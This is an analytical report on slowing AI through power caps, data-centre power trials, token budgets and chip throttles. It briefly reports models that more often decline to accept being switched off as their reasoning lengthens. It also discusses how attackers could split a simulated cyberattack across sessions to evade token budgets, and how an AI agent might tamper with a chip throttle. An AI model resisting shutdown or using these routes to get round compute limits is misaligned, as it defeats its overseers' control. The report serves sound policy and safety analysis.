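A power cap is more likely to slow training than single-user decode, because training keeps a GPU's arithmetic units much busier. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) measured how much power caps slow training. They work for Emerald AI, which sells software that makes data centres' power use more flexible, so they have a commercial interest in showing that training can tolerate reductions in power.

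Their measure is the Power Flexibility Index (PFI). For each cap, they divide the percentage of power saved by the percentage of throughput lost, and then average over the caps:

PFI = average of (1 − P/P_max) / (1 − T/T_max)

P and T are the GPUs' power and the job's throughput under a cap, and P_max and T_max are their values without one. If a cap cuts power by 30% and throughput by 20%, the ratio is 1.5. When a job's PFI is above 1, a cap reduces its power by a larger percentage than its throughput.

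Colangelo and colleagues made 131 half-hour training runs on between 8 and 32 H200s. They divided the runs into 25 groups, and each group repeated one job under different power caps, from 200 to 700 watts. Some jobs were pretraining, which builds a model's general abilities from a large body of text, and others were fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular use. Some models were dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token. Others had a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the weights for each token. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion.

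The PFI ranged from 1.10 to 2.67, so every job's speed fell by a smaller percentage than its power. Dividing 30% by the PFI gives the approximate loss of speed from a 30% power cut.

| Training job | Groups | Median PFI | Throughput lost if power falls by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense models, pretraining and fine-tuning | 14 | 1.27 | About 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts pretraining | 7 | 1.43 | About 21% |
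| Mixture-of-experts fine-tuning | 4 | 2.10 | About 14% |

The least flexible job would lose about 27% and the most flexible about 11%. With so few groups, only the difference between dense models and mixture-of-experts fine-tuning was statistically significant. A smaller set of runs on H100s gave similar values and nearly the same ranking.

Under a power cap, the H200 slows its cores but keeps its memory at full speed, so jobs that spend more of their time waiting for data lose less throughput. The 24% loss measured for dense models also fits the physics. A 30% power cut should reduce the throughput of the illustrative 700-watt chip by 17% under the cube law and by 42% if the voltage can't fall at all, and the measured loss is between these figures.

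These conversions are rough because the PFI averages mild caps with severe ones, and the ratio of power saved to throughput lost can depend on the depth of the cut. When Esfandiari and colleagues trained a dense model of 6.9 billion weights on their Blackwell GPU, HALO reduced average power by 32% and throughput by 15% (training took 18% longer), a ratio of about 2.1. They estimated that a much slower fixed clock would cut power by 56% and throughput by 38%, a ratio of about 1.5. Mild cuts may therefore reduce throughput less than the table suggests, and deep cuts may reduce it more.

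In total, HALO saved 19.4% of the training energy. The slower fixed clock would have saved 29%, but training would have taken 61% longer.

Colangelo and colleagues also simulated what a data centre could gain by knowing each job's PFI. Each simulated cluster ran 100 jobs, in a realistic mix of pretraining and fine-tuning, and had to cut its power by 30%. One rule cut every job by the same percentage. Another estimated each job's PFI from the GPU's activity readings and made deeper cuts where the estimate was high. The second rule recovered about 1,500 tokens per second per job, which was 63% of the gap between equal cuts and the best possible allocation.

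The simulation was an easy test because it used the same performance curves from which Colangelo and colleagues had calculated the PFI. They have not yet tried the rule on a live cluster. The goal was to process as many tokens as possible, whatever they were for, so the rule makes deeper cuts to jobs that use more power per token. This will tend to slow larger models more than small ones, and a data-centre owner might well want the opposite if the large model was the urgent project.

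### Devices that slow down when hot

Most phones have no fan, so their software limits heat by lowering the clock speed before the case becomes too hot to hold. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues had two phones write the same long essay 20 times, using a model with 1.5 billion weights and a one-second gap between runs. An iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40% of its peak speed within three runs, then levelled off at about 24 tokens per second. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra lost only about 15% over the 20 runs, but it ended up at about 10 tokens per second, less than half the iPhone's speed.

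A small AI accelerator attached to a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, wrote about 7 tokens per second throughout the same test, and the whole system drew less than 2 watts. Because the chip stayed cool, its speed was much more predictable than that of a faster chip that overheats.

Training heats a phone for hours at a time. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) trained add-on weights for a model of 3 billion weights on an iPhone 17 Pro, to adapt the model to one person's writing and preferences. Within minutes, the phone slowed to about half its cold speed. An app cannot choose the clock speed on an iPhone, so Geyko and colleagues tried schedules of pauses and short bursts. None recovered the lost speed, which is what the simple thermal model predicts.

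Slowing the chip from the start works better than pausing it. In *EnerInfer* (2026), a mobile device running at its default maximum clock wrote 690 tokens in 40 seconds before it reached its temperature limit. At a more economical setting, it wrote 37% more slowly but produced 1,784 tokens in 165 seconds before it got too hot, 2.6 times as much text. The economical setting therefore suits a user who wants one long answer, but the default is better for short questions because it is faster.

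The battery also limits how much training a phone can do on one charge. Geyko and colleagues found that training used about 0.04 joules per token, so a full charge of 55.6 kilojoules could cover at most about 1.4 million tokens. Adapting the model to a history of 405 product reviews took about half a charge, and a history of 987 reviews drained the battery before training finished.

Those figures were measured after Geyko and colleagues repaired a faulty piece of code in Apple's machine-learning software. The repair made training 1.47 times as fast and cut its energy use by a third, so the phone could do about 50% more work with the same battery and cooling. A limit on heat or energy therefore does not fix the amount of computation, because better software can do more within the same limit.

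### Why the results differ

Batch size seems to have opposite effects in the two GPU experiments. On the H200, a low cap hurt performance when batches were large. On the Blackwell GPUs, a cap hurt the batched chat service far less than the single request.

The effect of a cap depended partly on how close each workload's power use was to it. One request to a small model used less than a third of the H200's rated power, so even a severe cap had no effect until large batches and long answers increased power use. The 27-billion-weight model used 70% of the Blackwell GPUs' rated power with a single request, so a cap at half the rating left it with much less power than it needed.

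The tests also measured throughput under different conditions. Ma and colleagues gave the H200 a fixed batch to process as fast as it could, so any slowdown directly lowered throughput. The chat service received four requests per second regardless of its speed, and its spare capacity absorbed much of the slowdown. HALO kept its throughput for the same reason.

A power cap also slows some phases of work more than others. It has the most effect on work that keeps the arithmetic units busy, such as training and reading long prompts, and little effect on a small model writing for one user, whatever that user is doing. A cap of around 490 watts on every H200 in a data centre could slow the training of dense models by up to about a quarter while hardly slowing a lightly used chatbot.

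This makes a power cap a poor tool for slowing an AI system by a chosen amount. On the Blackwell GPUs, the single-request test ran at full speed at 400 watts but lost two-thirds of its speed at 300. Halving its speed would require searching for a setting between those two, and the right setting would change with the model, the batch size and the software. Saving energy alone is easier, because a controller can lower the cap until response times get too long.

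All these experiments measured speed and energy, and some also checked quality. Geyko and colleagues found that add-on weights trained on the phone worked as well as those trained on a server, and Esfandiari and colleagues found that slower clocks did not affect how well their model learned. None of the experiments measured how valuable or dangerous the work was, so a token of small talk counted the same as a token of working attack code. HALO would save energy in much the same way if every coding request in its test came from someone writing malware. The tests also kept the hardware fixed, but an operator who loses 44% of a GPU's throughput to a cap can rent more GPUs.

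## Trials in working data centres

In the bench tests, a power cap slowed whatever the chip was running. A data centre runs many jobs at once and some can wait, so an operator who has to cut power can slow those jobs and leave the urgent ones alone. Engineers tried this on an AI cluster in Phoenix in May 2025 and on another in London that December. Both clusters met every power target, and the highest-priority jobs kept all or nearly all of their speed.

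### POLCA and the unused fifth

An earlier system, POLCA, also sorted work by priority, but for a different purpose. Patel, Choukse and colleagues designed it after studying power traces from Microsoft's production clusters (*Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, 2024). Training clusters left only 2 to 3% of their allotted power unused at the peak, because thousands of GPUs compute in step and reach their highest draw together. Clusters that served finished models left about a fifth unused, because different requests reach the high-power prefill phase at different times.

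An operator could fill that gap with more servers if it could slow the GPUs whenever too many requests peaked at once. But Patel and colleagues found that the ordinary cloud controls took about 40 seconds to throttle a server, while the power had to come down within about ten. An emergency brake worked in five seconds but slowed every GPU drastically.

POLCA therefore acts early, lowering the clocks of GPUs doing low-priority work when the power of a row of racks passes a threshold. If the power keeps rising, it slows high-priority work too, and it uses the brake only as a last resort. In simulations based on six weeks of traces, the operator could add about 30% more servers, while the 99th-percentile response time for high-priority requests rose by less than 1.5%.

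POLCA slows some GPUs some of the time to run more of them, which increases total computation. In later work along the same lines, Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TAPAS*, took heat into account as well as power when scheduling requests. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) estimates that 57 racks could share a row limited to 600 kilowatts, though fewer would fit if requests to different racks arrived at the same time.

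### How Emerald Conductor meets a target

The Phoenix and London trials used Conductor, a program from Emerald AI. The grid operator sends Conductor a target that specifies how far to cut power, when to start, how long to hold the cut, and how quickly to reduce and restore power. Conductor then reads each job's label, which records how much delay the job's owner will accept. A model predicts how much power and speed each job would lose under each possible action, and Conductor picks a combination of actions that meets the target without delaying any job more than its owner will accept.

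Its main actions are capping the power of a job's GPUs, moving the job to fewer GPUs, and pausing the job. Capping takes effect almost immediately and allows fine adjustments. Pausing saves more power, but a training job must first save a checkpoint of its progress or it will lose work.

Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, compared two ways of dividing the slowdown among jobs. A "greedy" policy starts with the jobs that tolerate the most delay and affects as few jobs as possible. A "fair" policy slows all the flexible jobs in proportion to what each can accept. Capping jobs under the fair policy gave the best average throughput, while pausing jobs under the greedy policy disturbed the fewest.

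### Phoenix: a quarter less power for three hours

The Phoenix cluster had 256 NVIDIA A100s in a commercial Oracle data centre. Two local utilities asked for a 25% cut in power during the daily peak in demand. The cluster had to hold the cut for three hours, take 15 minutes to ramp down and up, and stay below its earlier power level afterwards. It met these requirements on 1 and 3 May 2025. In another test, it responded to a replay of a 2020 emergency in California by cutting power by 15% and then by a further 10%.

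Each job had one of four labels. Flex 0 jobs could not lose any speed, while Flex 1, 2 and 3 jobs could lose up to 10, 25 and 50% of their throughput respectively, averaged over three to six hours. The jobs came in four mixes of pretraining runs for models with 7 and 13 billion weights, and fine-tuning and inference on a Llama model with 8 billion. The last column of the table weights each job's allowance by its number of GPUs.

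| Job mix | Flex 0 GPUs | Flex 1 GPUs | Flex 2 GPUs | Flex 3 GPUs | Average loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% training, 20% inference | 48 | 0 | 48 | 160 | 36% |
| 50% training, 50% inference | 112 | 0 | 32 | 112 | 25% |
| 50% training, 50% inference, all flexible | 0 | 48 | 80 | 128 | 35% |
| 90% training, 10% inference | 32 | 0 | 64 | 160 | 38% |

Across 33 experiments and 212 jobs, no job lost more speed than its label allowed. Colangelo and colleagues chart the actual losses but do not list them, so the allowances are the firmest figures available. They are generous enough that, in three of the four mixes, the cluster could have lost a larger share of its speed than of its power without any job exceeding its allowance. Because losses are averaged, a Flex 3 job could stop completely for the three hours of the cut and still lose only 50% over six hours.

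The chart for 3 May shows jobs labelled Flex 1, 2 and 3. Only one mix contained Flex 1 jobs, and no job in that mix had full protection. The 3 May event probably used that mix. The team had also profiled every job beforehand, which an operator with unfamiliar customers could not do. The 25% is a share of the GPUs' power, not the whole building's.

### London: a faster cut on newer chips

The London trial used 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs at a data centre run by the cloud company Nebius. The cluster drew about 130 kilowatts and ran for five days. National Grid, the British network company, and EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, sent the power targets, some without warning.

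The full report, Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius' *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), lists 22 events containing more than 200 power targets. National Grid's press release, *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*, incorrectly gives the number of simulated grid events as more than 200. One event could include many targets. In one test, for example, the cluster followed a signal of the grid's carbon emissions that changed every five minutes.

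The press release also gives the fastest cut as more than a third in under a minute. According to the full report, the cluster cut its power by 30% within 40 seconds in a replay of a 2019 power failure, and by 40% in roughly a minute in a separate test. The press release's figure probably comes from partway through the 40% cut.

The partners also asked for longer cuts of 10 to 40%, lasting between two and ten hours. The ten-hour run that the report documents was a cut of only 10%. During that run, the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal throughput. Lower-priority jobs ran more slowly or later, and the partners show the losses for these jobs only in a chart.

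In London, the promise was that critical jobs would keep their service levels and flexible jobs would absorb the cut, which was less specific than the promise in Phoenix. All the jobs listed in the report were fine-tuning runs on models of up to 70 billion weights. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) also lists batch inference, meaning large sets of prompts whose answers nobody is waiting for. The test was harder than Phoenix in one respect, because Conductor had no advance information about which jobs would start or when.

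Williams and colleagues also tried moving work to another site instead of delaying it. They ran the same language model on two clusters of 80 H100s, one in Virginia and one in Illinois, and capped the Virginia GPUs at 375 watts for three hours. A load balancer sent some requests to Illinois, where power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts. In Virginia, the wait for the first token of an answer rose by about 30 milliseconds, which few users would notice. The requests came from a test program. The method also requires the second site to have spare GPUs.

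### How far "no disruption" goes

When the London cluster cut its demand, the jobs labelled critical "continued to run as normal", as National Grid says, but other jobs slowed down or waited. The 98.8% figure comes from a mild cut. For the 40% cut, the partners report only that the highest-priority jobs kept their performance.

Neither trial tested whether a busy chatbot can use less power without its users noticing. The London jobs included no live service, and in Phoenix, Conductor did not limit real-time inference. The Virginia test came closest, but users' requests went elsewhere.

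The trials also had a larger share of jobs that could be slowed or paused than some data centres do. In Phoenix, 56 to 100% of the GPUs ran jobs that could be slowed. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) used workload records to estimate the power drawn by 155,410 Alibaba GPUs over 185 days. Low-priority jobs used about a fifth of the power that went into GPU jobs. Pausing all of them would have cut the power for GPU jobs by only 12%, and the whole facility's power by only about 6%, because paused GPUs still draw power.

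Li counted only low-priority jobs. High-priority training and offline inference used another third of the GPU job power, so an operator willing to slow important training runs could cut more. But Li also assumed that every low-priority job would stop on command, which nobody has tested on that fleet. Alibaba could have offered less for longer cuts. With 95% reliability, it could have cut 2.51 megawatts for one hour but only 1.95 megawatts for a whole day.

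Some of Emerald AI's partners also have a commercial interest in these results. National Grid discloses that its venture arm and NVIDIA's have both invested in Emerald AI. *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026) reports that Emerald AI raised $150 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $1.05 billion. The London power results deserve more trust than these interests might suggest, because National Grid and EPRI chose the targets without telling Emerald AI, and Nebius supplied readings from its rack meters. The claims about job performance lack a comparable outside check.

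### When the limit never lifts

Grid operators want these cuts for a small part of the year. Colangelo and colleagues cite an estimate that the US grid could take up to 100 gigawatts of new data centres if the centres cut their power by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. That would reduce each centre's annual energy use by about 0.6%. A permanent 25% limit would reduce it by 44 times as much.

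A data centre can catch up on work delayed by a temporary reduction in power. Li estimated what would happen if Alibaba's fleet gave up 2.32 megawatts for four hours and then did all the postponed work. Jobs would have to repeat whatever they had done since their last checkpoint, so the fleet would use slightly more energy than if it had never paused. Li therefore calls load relief "a power service rather than an energy saving". Catching up would take about four and a half hours if the rest of the fleet's work gave up a tenth of its power to make room.

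A permanent limit leaves no later period at full speed in which to catch up. Suppose a cluster can do 110 units of work a day and receives 100. If it loses a quarter of its speed for three hours, it falls about two units behind and catches up in a little over five hours. If the slowdown is permanent, it can do only 82.5 units a day, and the backlog grows by 17.5 units a day until people stop sending work.

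Which jobs wait would still depend on their priority labels. If half of the work is urgent, it takes 50 of the 82.5 units and the other half gets 32.5, or 65% of what it needs. A promise that a job will lose at most 50% of its speed over six hours does not cover a job that never reaches the front of the queue. The owner would eventually have to refuse work, use machines elsewhere or do more work per watt.

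Getting more work out of each watt may be the easiest of these. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes a controller that sets power separately for the GPUs doing prefill and those doing decode. In tests on a single server node, it delivered 18 to 22% more on-time tokens per megawatt of supply than the same hardware without it. If the illustrative cluster gained 20% from such a controller, its capacity would rise from 82.5 units to 99, almost enough to meet demand again. Like the improvement from the repair to Apple's phone software, this would be a one-time gain.

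The size of its grid connection already sets a permanent limit on every data centre's power, and companies mostly want flexibility so that they can get a larger connection sooner. In Britain, the queue for new demand connections grew from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025. In the United States, data-centre companies are offering flexibility in exchange for faster connections, but *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) found that they and the utilities still lacked common operating rules.

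In September 2026, Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA founded an alliance to promote flexible data centres. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) lists "faster, larger connections for AI infrastructure" among the benefits. The alliance's launch partners include National Grid and the AI developer Anthropic (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA And Google Want AI Data Centers To Give Power Back*). Emerald AI and its partners have also planned a flexible data centre of nearly 100 megawatts in Virginia, more than 700 times the size of the London cluster. If these projects succeed, temporary throttling will increase total AI computation.

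Priority labels are much more selective than a uniform power cap, which a safety regulator might want. But the labels in these trials record how much delay a job's owner will tolerate, so a dangerous project that its owner considered urgent would be among the last to slow down.

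## What models can still do on a fixed compute budget

A budget for the total computation on each task can change a model's answer, unlike a power cap. Recent tests measure how far models' success rates fall under such budgets, on both useful tasks and simulated cyberattacks.

### How a budget takes effect

The simplest way to enforce a compute budget is to count tokens and stop the model at the limit. For an agent, the count should include what the model reads as well as what it writes, because the agent's software usually sends the record of earlier steps back to the model at each step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, counts both. A limit of a million tokens counted this way allows much less work than a limit of a million written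 tokens.

Effort settings are looser limits because they change the average amount of computation without guaranteeing a maximum. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models how many tokens they could use for reasoning. Larger allowances led to longer reasoning, but the correlation was modest.

An operator can also meet a budget by switching to a smaller model. A model does about two floating-point operations per token for each weight it uses, not counting attention, which adds work on long texts. A budget of 10^17 operations therefore covers about a million tokens from a model that uses 50 billion weights per token, or ten million from one that uses 5 billion. The smaller model can try more approaches, but it may be unable to solve a hard problem however many tokens it generates.

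Allowing fewer attempts saves computation too, but a limit on each attempt is weak if users can start again. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted a success if any of the ten found the right answer. Using ten shorter runs raised average success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, the increase was only from 67% to 70%, because each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. Users benefit from the extra attempts only if they can recognise the right answer.

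### Why returns usually diminish

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the record of a run grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs the software reported whether each one was right.

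The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the usual level in published tests. Where that level varies, the table gives the top of its range.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
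| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so it amounts to between one and two more solutions per model. The software tests show small gains partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that performance on these tests rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens. A cap of 16 million tokens would therefore barely reduce a model's performance on programming tasks, while a cap of 1 million could reduce it a lot.

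Many runs ended before reaching their token limit, so the budget had no effect on them. When the software gave no feedback on correctness, at least 92% of runs on the medical, mathematics and software repair tests ended because the model kept repeating the same answer. But about a third of the TerminalBench runs used up their tokens, and all six models were still improving at the limit.

For security tasks, AISI found a simple pattern, which it describes in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

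S = S₀ + b log₂(B / B₀)

S is the success rate at budget B, S₀ is the rate at a smaller budget B₀, and b is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so b is about 5.4 percentage points. Halving the 50-million-token budget would lower the success rate only from 30% to about 25%. To halve the success rate, an operator would have to cut the budget to about a seventh.

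The likely reason is that tasks vary widely in length. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, and found that the two rose roughly in proportion. Each doubling of the budget therefore lets models complete another batch of longer tasks. The relationship is loose, and AISI's rule of thumb (thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week) is steeper than its fitted curve.

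### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A tighter budget occasionally improves the answer. Gema and colleagues designed tasks to show this. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probability puzzles and then asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, answered correctly nearly every time without extended reasoning. As its reasoning allowance grew, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90%, because it kept trying to use the irrelevant numbers.

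In another task, the same model predicted students' grades from their habits. When it reasoned for longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely fixed this. On logic puzzles, the model's accuracy rose, fell and then rose again as its reasoning budget grew, so no single rule for setting the budget would have worked for it.

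The most striking result has less to do with budgets. When Gema and colleagues let DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, choose how long to reason, its accuracy on the counting task with five distractions fell from 70% in its shorter answers to 30% in its longer ones. It showed no such drop when they set the allowance. An answer may be long because the model has already made a mistake, in which case cutting it short wouldn't help.

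These failures are also fairly rare. Gema and colleagues saw no decline on standard arithmetic tests, and OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning on one version of the counting task. Training can reduce the problem too. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes audio models that lost accuracy when they reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning steps, accuracy rose with reasoning length until it peaked at 77.1%, at only 35 to 40 tokens.

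Gema and colleagues also asked models multiple-choice questions about being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of answers accepting this fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose slightly from 72% to 76% for o3, and hardly changed for R1. A token budget might therefore make one model's stated attitudes look safer and another's slightly worse. The test covered only what the models said, and Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preference was real.

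### Unsolved mathematics at $300 a problem

In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, set models a much harder task under a fixed budget. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 open questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing such problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. Models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. They had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

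Of the five models tested, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 problems, and it solved two (3%). It disproved a statement about graphs in 15 hours for $218 and proved one about prime numbers in 16 hours for $247.

Epoch's software undercounted Astra's spending. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used an older model's, which were about half as high. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that the failed attempts had actually spent between $545 and $572 when they stopped. Adamczewski and Bloom, who wrote the paper, therefore did not count a third solution, which had cost $405. Astra also worked with a display of its remaining budget, which showed about $140 left when it had already spent $300. It might have worked differently with the correct figure.

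Epoch also ran less systematic attempts, with larger budgets and different software around the model. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate roughly $10,000 per solved problem for attempts at $300 each. Some of the extra money went to solving the same problems again, so the comparison exaggerates how quickly returns fall. The three additional problems each had a solution that cost between $363 and $617, not far above the $300 limit. Most of the money went to failed attempts, including 172 on 56 other problems, none of which Astra solved.

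A smaller budget would have reduced the number of problems solved by more than the doubling rule suggests. In repeated attempts, Astra solved the graph problem six times out of six, for between $47 and $271, and the prime number problem four times out of four, for between $154 and $249. Only two of those ten solutions, both to the graph problem, cost less than $100. With a third of the budget, a single attempt at each problem would have solved about 0.3 problems on average instead of two. The sample is very small, and a model that knew its budget was smaller might have worked faster. Still, for work at the edge of a model's ability, most of the benefit may come from the last part of the budget.

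### Simulated network attacks

AISI measures dangerous ability by testing how well a model can solve short, self-contained security puzzles and break into a simulated computer network, called a "cyber range".

On the short puzzles, success followed the doubling rule. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the larger limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI also estimated the longest security task, measured in human working time, that the best models could complete with 80% reliability. The estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so cutting the budget to one-twentieth reduced the length to about one-seventh.

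A longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated attacks of this kind by up to 59%. The operator needed no particular skill for this.

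Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a cyberattack simulation. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that an early version succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. AISI found that the early version was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that the later version levelled off before the limit, with most of the steps complete.

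AISI's partner Irregular, a security company, suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On hard tasks, this cost is high when the budget per attempt is very small, because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the model wastes tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. A cap below the budget with the lowest cost per success makes attacks more expensive, while a cap above it may save the attacker money by ending hopeless attempts.

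### Whether a budget stops attacks before useful work

On these figures, a cap of 16 million tokens per task looks very selective. Compared with a 30-million-token cap, it would lower the models' scores on software repair by about 0.3 points and have no noticeable effect on medical questions. But with the 16-million-token cap, no model in AISI's tests up to July 2026 could have completed The Last Ones.

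A token cap blocks long tasks and allows short ones, whether or not they are dangerous. Most of the short security tasks that models can solve need fewer than 10 million tokens, so a cap of 16 million would still allow them. Some valuable work needs far more. AISI cites a test in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program, a job that would take a human engineer weeks. The two Erdős solutions in the benchmark run each cost more than $200, about 20 times the average cost of AISI's short security runs. A budget large enough for that kind of mathematics would also be enough for many attacks.

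An attacker could also split a long attack across several sessions. In AISI's tests, the model already replaces its earlier record with a summary and works from that. The attacker could probably save such a summary and continue in a new session with a fresh budget, since any access the model had gained would still be there. To prevent this, the service would have to recognise that the sessions belong to one task, even if they come from different accounts.

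McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra computation helps most when a model can test its work and try again. Programming and attacks both allow this, because the model can see whether the code runs or the login works. Medical advice gives much less immediate feedback and hardly benefits from a larger budget. A tight budget would therefore slow attackers, but it would also slow programmers and mathematicians, while barely affecting a medical chatbot. No budget in these experiments cut dangerous work much more than useful work of the same length and kind.

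### Why a budget for one model does not fit the next

In December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a better-defended range with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

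A regulatory limit of $300 per task on GPT-6 Astra would have allowed both of the Erdős solutions and stopped a typical run on Zero Energy, which is close to an ideal result. With GPT-6.2 Astra, a typical attack would have finished $132 under the same limit. Any limit fixed in law would likewise allow more as models became more efficient.

The Zero Energy runs don't show how often such attacks would work elsewhere. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. These conditions affect the absolute costs more than the comparison between the two models, because both attacked the same range.

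Cheaper models can also catch up with expensive ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on short security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. Someone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computers can ignore any token budget that a commercial service enforces.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks they analysed. The newer models also solved harder tasks and succeeded more reliably, which was a larger and more consistent change. A regulator who tracked only how many tokens models need for familiar tasks would miss much of what a new model could do within the old limit.

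### From benchmarks to real work

Scores at a fixed budget allow a fair comparison between models tested under the same rules. But if a model's success was still rising at the limit, it could do more with a larger budget than its score shows. AISI limits some of its security tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this limit is low, particularly for recent models.

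A benchmark's rules can also make a model look better than it would in practice. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly added 25 points when it received feedback on whether it was right, and only 9 when it didn't. A consultant or doctor using the same model has no software to provide that feedback, so a larger budget may help them less than the benchmark suggests. This may apply less to attackers, who often find out whether an attempt worked.

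The Erdős test is unusually strict because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. For an earlier AI solution to a different Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a newsletter post, reports OpenAI's claim that an internal version of Astra solved ten open problems for a total of roughly $2,000 in tokens. That is about $200 per problem, a fiftieth of the cost in Epoch's run. But OpenAI's figure covers problems that the model solved, uses an older model's prices, and leaves out the later work of formalising the proofs, so it can't be used to estimate what a $300 budget would buy on a new problem.

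The best score in Epoch AI's own test, 3%, was a poor guide to what a developer with its own models and budget could soon do. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, two months after the test. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

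## Chips built or altered to run AI more slowly

A token budget works only when the service enforces it, and anyone with administrator rights can undo an ordinary power cap or clock lock. Some researchers therefore want to build the limit into the chip. The most detailed design is from Ma and Forzani at Princeton University, who in July 2026 described four ways to throttle a GPU through its memory system. It exists only in simulation. Two earlier limits reached customers, one on a gaming card and one on a data-centre GPU made for export, but neither achieved much for long.

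### What the Princeton design has to withstand

Ma and Forzani plan for an adversary that may be an AI agent, a malicious person or both. The agent can run any code on the machine, rewrite the low-level programs that do its own calculations, and interfere with the operating system. The person may also have physical access to the chip. The throttle has no software interface, so no program can change its setting.

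They also assume that nobody can alter the circuits inside the chip. That is a reasonable assumption about an AI agent acting through software, but less so about a government with a laboratory. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that microscopes and ion beams for inspecting and modifying finished chips are getting cheaper.

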